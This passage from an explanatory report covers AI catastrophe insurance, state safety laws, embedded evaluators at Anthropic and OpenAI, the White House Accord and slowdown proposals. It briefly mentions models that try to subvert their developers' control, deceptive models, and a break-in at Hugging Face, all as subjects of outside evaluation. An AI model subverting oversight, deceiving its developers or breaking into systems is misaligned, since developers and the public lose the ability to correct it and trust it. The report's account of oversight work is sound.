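If an insurer covered the whole $2 billion and charged only its expected cost, a developer that runs the test would pay a premium of $20 million, and one that doesn't would pay $60 million. Running the test would therefore save the developer $40 million on its premium, at a cost of $12 million in money and lost time. Even the start-up worth $300 million would have this incentive, as long as the law required it to buy the insurance. Without that requirement, it would have little reason to buy the insurance, since most of the cover would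 protect other people.

Premiums also turn a possible future loss into a current expense. Trout cites research showing that managers neglect rare disasters, partly because they hold their jobs for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter. A venture-backed company that will probably fail anyway has little to fear from a lawsuit in five years, but it would have to pay a premium this year. The insurer gains nothing if its customer launches before a rival.

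Besides setting prices, insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it unless it takes certain precautions, or reject a claim if it broke the terms. Nuclear insurers inspect power plants and adjust premiums based on what they find. Car insurers developed crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags. In one American study, drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average, and then became 30 percent safer.

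All this depends on whether the insurer can tell if the developer ran the test. If it can't, it has to charge the same price either way. The developer then keeps the $12 million it gains by skipping the test, while the insurer pays for any accident. This is an example of moral hazard, where insured people take less care because somebody else bears the loss. The insurer could make the developer pay the first part of any loss, but in this example that part would have to exceed $600 million.

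Insurers can also reduce lawsuits without reducing harm. Trout cites research that found cyber insurers hired lawyers who helped companies hide damaging information, and employment-claims insurers coached employers on how to avoid being sued. Other insurers have set premiums too low in order to win customers from competitors. Insurers also did badly with asbestos, where claims arrived decades after people had breathed in the fibres, too late for higher premiums to change anyone's behaviour. Harm from AI might appear quickly, as in a cyberattack, or slowly enough to cause the same problem.

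### What insurers cover

Most developers' existing insurance policies have no terms specific to AI. At the end of 2025, brokers generally expected these policies to cover familiar problems such as false answers and copyright claims, according to Trout. But insurers were already adding exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

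Other companies sell insurance designed for AI. Trout lists start-ups including Armilla AI and Testudo, along with the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re. Their products cover small and medium-sized accidents that hurt the customers using an AI system. Companies already have good commercial reasons to prevent these accidents.

Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment on any single claim. Anthropic's warning to investors about the limits of the insurance industry suggests that the gap remained in October 2026.

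### A narrow mandate

Trout proposes a law that would make the leading developers insure against catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. He would exclude everyday errors, which customers already punish, and would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns. Ideally, one specialised insurer would provide the cover, preferably a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers).

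In a mutual insurer, developers would help pay for each other's accidents, so each would have a reason to insist that the others test properly. The insurer could also fund safety research that no single developer wants to pay for because its rivals would benefit too. Trout thinks a broad insurance mandate with low coverage limits would be worse.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and would presumably welcome a bigger market, though he says his employer did not fund the research. The main weakness of the idea is that cover is limited. If insurers can pay at most $20 billion, premiums reflect only the first $20 billion of harm, which is 0.4 percent of the damage from a $5 trillion accident. Trout replies that precautions against large accidents should also make even larger ones less likely, and he has suggested elsewhere that the government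 could charge premiums for the part that no insurer will cover. The mutual's owners would also share an interest in lenient rules where outsiders would bear the loss instead of the mutual.

### Small firms and incumbents

Safety rules can cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, because writing a safety framework takes about the same work at both. In Tsoy's model, strict standards can also drive a supplier out of the market. Weak standards do not lower safety investment in that model, though they do in an earlier one without competing businesses.

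The $500 million revenue threshold in the American laws addresses this objection. Smaller companies that train a frontier model only have to report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses. The main fines in all three laws apply only to large developers, so a small one that failed to report an incident wouldn't face them. A large company can't avoid the rules by moving its model into a small subsidiary, because the revenue of companies under common control counts toward the threshold.

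The revenue threshold exempts the developers that liability deters least. A start-up with a powerful model, little revenue and investors who want fast growth has less to lose in court than Google, and it is also exempt from the main duties of all three state laws. The original version of New York's law defined large developers by computing power instead of revenue. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed. One possible remedy is to apply the main duties to anyone who trains a model above the size limit. Training such a model already costs so much that a few more safety staff would add little to the total.

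Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers amended SB 315 partly in response to concerns from Anthropic. The amendments clarified who can be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets. They may simply have made the audits more workable. The current laws seem unlikely to protect incumbents, since they impose their heaviest duties only on companies that are already large.

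The objection applies more strongly to compulsory insurance. If the biggest developers owned the only insurer, they could keep out a new competitor by refusing to cover it or charging it too much. A mandate would need a regulator who could check the premiums and make the insurer accept any developer that met the published safety conditions.

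## Outside testing and agreements between competitors

Fines, lawsuits and insurance premiums work only if somebody finds out that a company skipped a step. Outside testers can reveal skipped steps, but they don't change what the company gains by launching before a rival. Competitors can reduce that gain by agreeing to a common limit, though they still need a way to detect who is breaking it.

The earlier invented examples show why a developer may need both. When a failure would have wiped customers' files and a rival was about to launch, skipping the test gained the company $32 million against an expected loss of $16 million. Publicity about the missing test would have to cost the company another $16 million to change its decision. But $24 million of the gain was due to competition with the rival. If both companies had to wait a month, testing would cost each of them only $8 million and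 prevent an expected loss of $16 million, so both would want to test.

A common delay helps less when the failure mostly hurts strangers. In that case, skipping the test gained the company $12 million, $4 million of it from rivals, against an expected loss of $6 million. If every company waited, testing would still cost each one $8 million and save it only $6 million, so competitors left to themselves might well agree to skip it. With a common delay, though, bad publicity would only have to cost a company just over $2 million to make testing worthwhile, compared with over $6 million if its rivals weren't waiting.

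### Six testers inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to its internal systems. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes the access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture.

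METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly that a redaction was excessive as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team works separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. Anthropic worries about leaks because the same evaluators may also work for its competitors.

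Anthropic's other evaluators get less favorable terms than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Hard bargaining may partly explain METR's terms. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

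### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own task and terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with restricted access to staff |
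| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a second study awaiting agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

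These are useful questions, and no law required OpenAI to invite anyone to answer them. But none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz regards that check as an evaluator's primary job. If OpenAI cut short a planned test, as it reportedly did before launching GPT-4o, these assessors might never learn of it. A second study by Transluce, planned for early 2027, should come closer to such a check because it would cover how test results influence release decisions.

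The assessors will also hear less from employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carried the report, explains that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, they have to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule would probably worry an employee who wants to report a skipped test. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face break-in, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. The firings may have been justified, but they could make other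 staff more reluctant to talk.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Its earlier arrangements were more limited. When two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days on site in all and handed much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they considered significantly worse than their own.

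### Who decides what the testers see

Both companies choose their outside testers. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can in many cases also approve each member of the assessors' teams. METR had proposed a broad survey of how models misbehave, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed study was narrower. METR sets its own priorities within the chosen training run.

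OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. This right is useful because it lets readers see where the evidence stops, although a report with many such refusals would leave them guessing.

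Money creates another possible conflict. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should own no shares in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But developers give it model access and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An evaluator that angered a developer could therefore lose resources for its other work as well as the assignment. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks its task looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which eases the concern somewhat.

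Under the rights that the two companies have described, testers can look and publish but can't delay a launch. A tester who found a dangerous fault the day before a release would have to persuade someone who can stop it, such as OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's board.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is probably that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner.

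### What METR has reported so far

The first review that METR published after the October announcement still followed older rules. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not redact anything.

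Two weeks later METR published a much deeper investigation, for which it had access to internal data and staff for about 11 weeks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this work also began before the embedded team arrived and was separate from it. The investigation mainly examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, an estimate that is also very uncertain, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them little thought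 and an individual's speed-up doesn't mean the whole company speeds up by the same amount.

The most important finding for safety practices is in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In August the company said it did not believe it had reached the threshold.

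METR disagreed with Anthropic about an uncertain estimate, but did not accuse it of skipping anything. A company in a hurry is most likely to get such an estimate wrong in its own favour. Without METR, outsiders would have had only Anthropic's word that it was still below the threshold.

Outsiders still cannot check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders cannot tell how much each one influenced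 the decision. The October review needed no redactions, perhaps because its reviewers had seen much less.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence".

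Companies that train and deploy the most capable models agreed to four layers of control:

- They will monitor what their models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They will also make sure that models do not break into other systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
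- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them and ensure that the company deals with what they find.

The fourth layer could make outside testing more powerful, because an auditor who reports to a board committee doesn't have to rely on managers to pass on bad news. An auditor who asked which tests OpenAI's monitoring software covered could have found the gap in coverage that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

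But the auditor judges whether controls "are operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, so a company with weak controls can pass if they work as designed, as it can under the Illinois audits. The accord names no official auditor or standard way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves the companies to work out standards in regular meetings. It contains no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the text says it may make sense to turn the measures into law later.

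It also sets no limit on speed, which is why Gan's model implies that it would not slow the race.

### Proposals to slow down

The AI company employees who signed the July petition asked for the means to set a limit, so companies do not yet have a limit to violate.

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay that urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Huang and Trump rejected it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Huang had a commercial reason to object because his company sells the chips that fast development requires. The developers also had a commercial reason to support a shared slowdown, since it would ease the competition between them. The plan relied on each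 company to restrain itself. In his November essay, which also announced Anthropic's six-week delay, Amodei called for a law that would bind every leading developer. A government could then enforce a limit on the pace of development, which existing state laws do not set.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed capability thresholds, which are limits based on what a model can do rather than how quickly it got there. Developers could move as fast as they liked below a threshold, but would have to improve their safeguards or pause once they reached it.

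METR's investigation is a good test of how well anyone could measure either kind of limit, and the results are not very encouraging. A promise to slow down needs a starting rate to measure against. By one index of test scores, Anthropic was improving 1.9 times as fast in the year after October 2025 as before. If it had promised to cut that faster rate by a third, it would still have been improving 1.27 times as fast as in the earlier period.

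Inspectors also have to choose what to measure. Computing power is relatively easy to track because it requires large buildings full of chips. But METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation, so an agreement that limited only that growth would have missed it. An inspector could instead check how much computing power a developer uses to make models more capable, but the developer would have to label each computing job honestly, and a lot of research serves both safety and capability.

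Thresholds avoid the problem of the starting point, but results close to a threshold are hard to judge. The 95 percent confidence interval for the figure of 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so an honest developer and an honest inspector could easily disagree about whether the developer had crossed a threshold of 2. Thresholds for specific dangers, like the hacking rating that led OpenAI to pause a training run in August, may be clearer. Even then, a developer that expects a bad result has a reason to test less, so the inspector should run the test or at least watch it.

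Slow detection is another weakness. The acceleration at Anthropic began around October 2025, and METR published its estimate 13 months later. A rival that had slowed down in good faith could have lost a great deal in that time. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that companies will stop pacing if each learns too late that the other is racing. A permanently embedded evaluator could report much sooner.

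METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might be able to assure each company that the other is keeping to a limit, without revealing how the other's models work. It would need similar access at both companies, but OpenAI has opened only one training run. Both companies would also have to trust METR not to leak their secrets to each other.

### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because they usually harm customers. Companies that agree to release new products more slowly may be doing what the law is meant to prevent, even if their motive is safety. A company that slows down on its own does not take this antitrust risk, and neither do companies that obey a law requiring all of them to slow down.

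In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Executives can say the same thing in public without having agreed on anything, so the subscribers will presumably have to show more than similar statements. Still, the suit came six days after Amodei's essay, and companies' lawyers have probably noticed it.

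Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. They may both be right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies share or agree on. Sharing a method for detecting deceptive models, or telling a rival about a faulty test supplier, does little harm to customers. Agreeing on release dates or on how fast models may improve is much closer to what the law forbids. The regular meetings planned under the White House Accord could cover either kind of topic.

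In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to withdraw if companies start using safety meetings to fix prices. It would probably be enough for sharing test methods, but would do less for a pacing agreement, because a regulator's promise not to sue does not stop subscribers from suing. A shared limit on pace would need an exemption passed by Congress or a law that imposes the limit directly.

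### Whether limits help the leaders, or China

Limits on speed can protect the companies that are already ahead. Suppose a developer is four months behind the leader and a rule makes everyone go half as fast. The developer would then need eight months to reach the leader's current position. The leader could use the extra time to sign up customers and would face less pressure to cut prices. Executives who call for a slowdown may sincerely fear the technology and also welcome this result.

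How much a limit protects the leading companies depends on its design. A capability threshold holds back only the developers that have reached it, so the others can catch up. This does little to protect a leader, but it also leaves more companies close to the dangerous level. Lawmakers could exempt smaller developers from a speed limit, but that would have the same drawback as the revenue threshold in the state laws. The safest protection for newcomers is probably to keep the leading companies from writing or enforcing the rules.

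The objection about China is harder to answer. A limit on American companies would not bind Chinese ones, so the United States might lose its lead and the danger might come from a less careful developer instead. This is a strong argument against a long American slowdown but a weak one against an extra month of testing. If the best Chinese developer were six months behind and never slowed down, a six-week pause would use up about a quarter of the American lead, while a year's pause would more than eliminate it.

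A developer can also use a pause to protect its lead. Anthropic used part of its delay to make its models harder to steal, and preventing one theft may preserve more of a developer's lead than it loses by waiting. Withholding research findings also slows competitors that are behind, which was one of McCandlish's reasons for redacting METR's report.

An international agreement would answer the objection more fully. The employees' petition sought one, and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new public campaign, Team Human, that demands one. Like an American company, China's government might be interested because a loss of control over AI anywhere could hurt it. But the American and Chinese governments would both have to let inspectors see some of their most closely guarded technology. METR took 11 weeks to reach an uncertain estimate at a company that had invited it in, and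 inspectors in a rival country could expect much less help.
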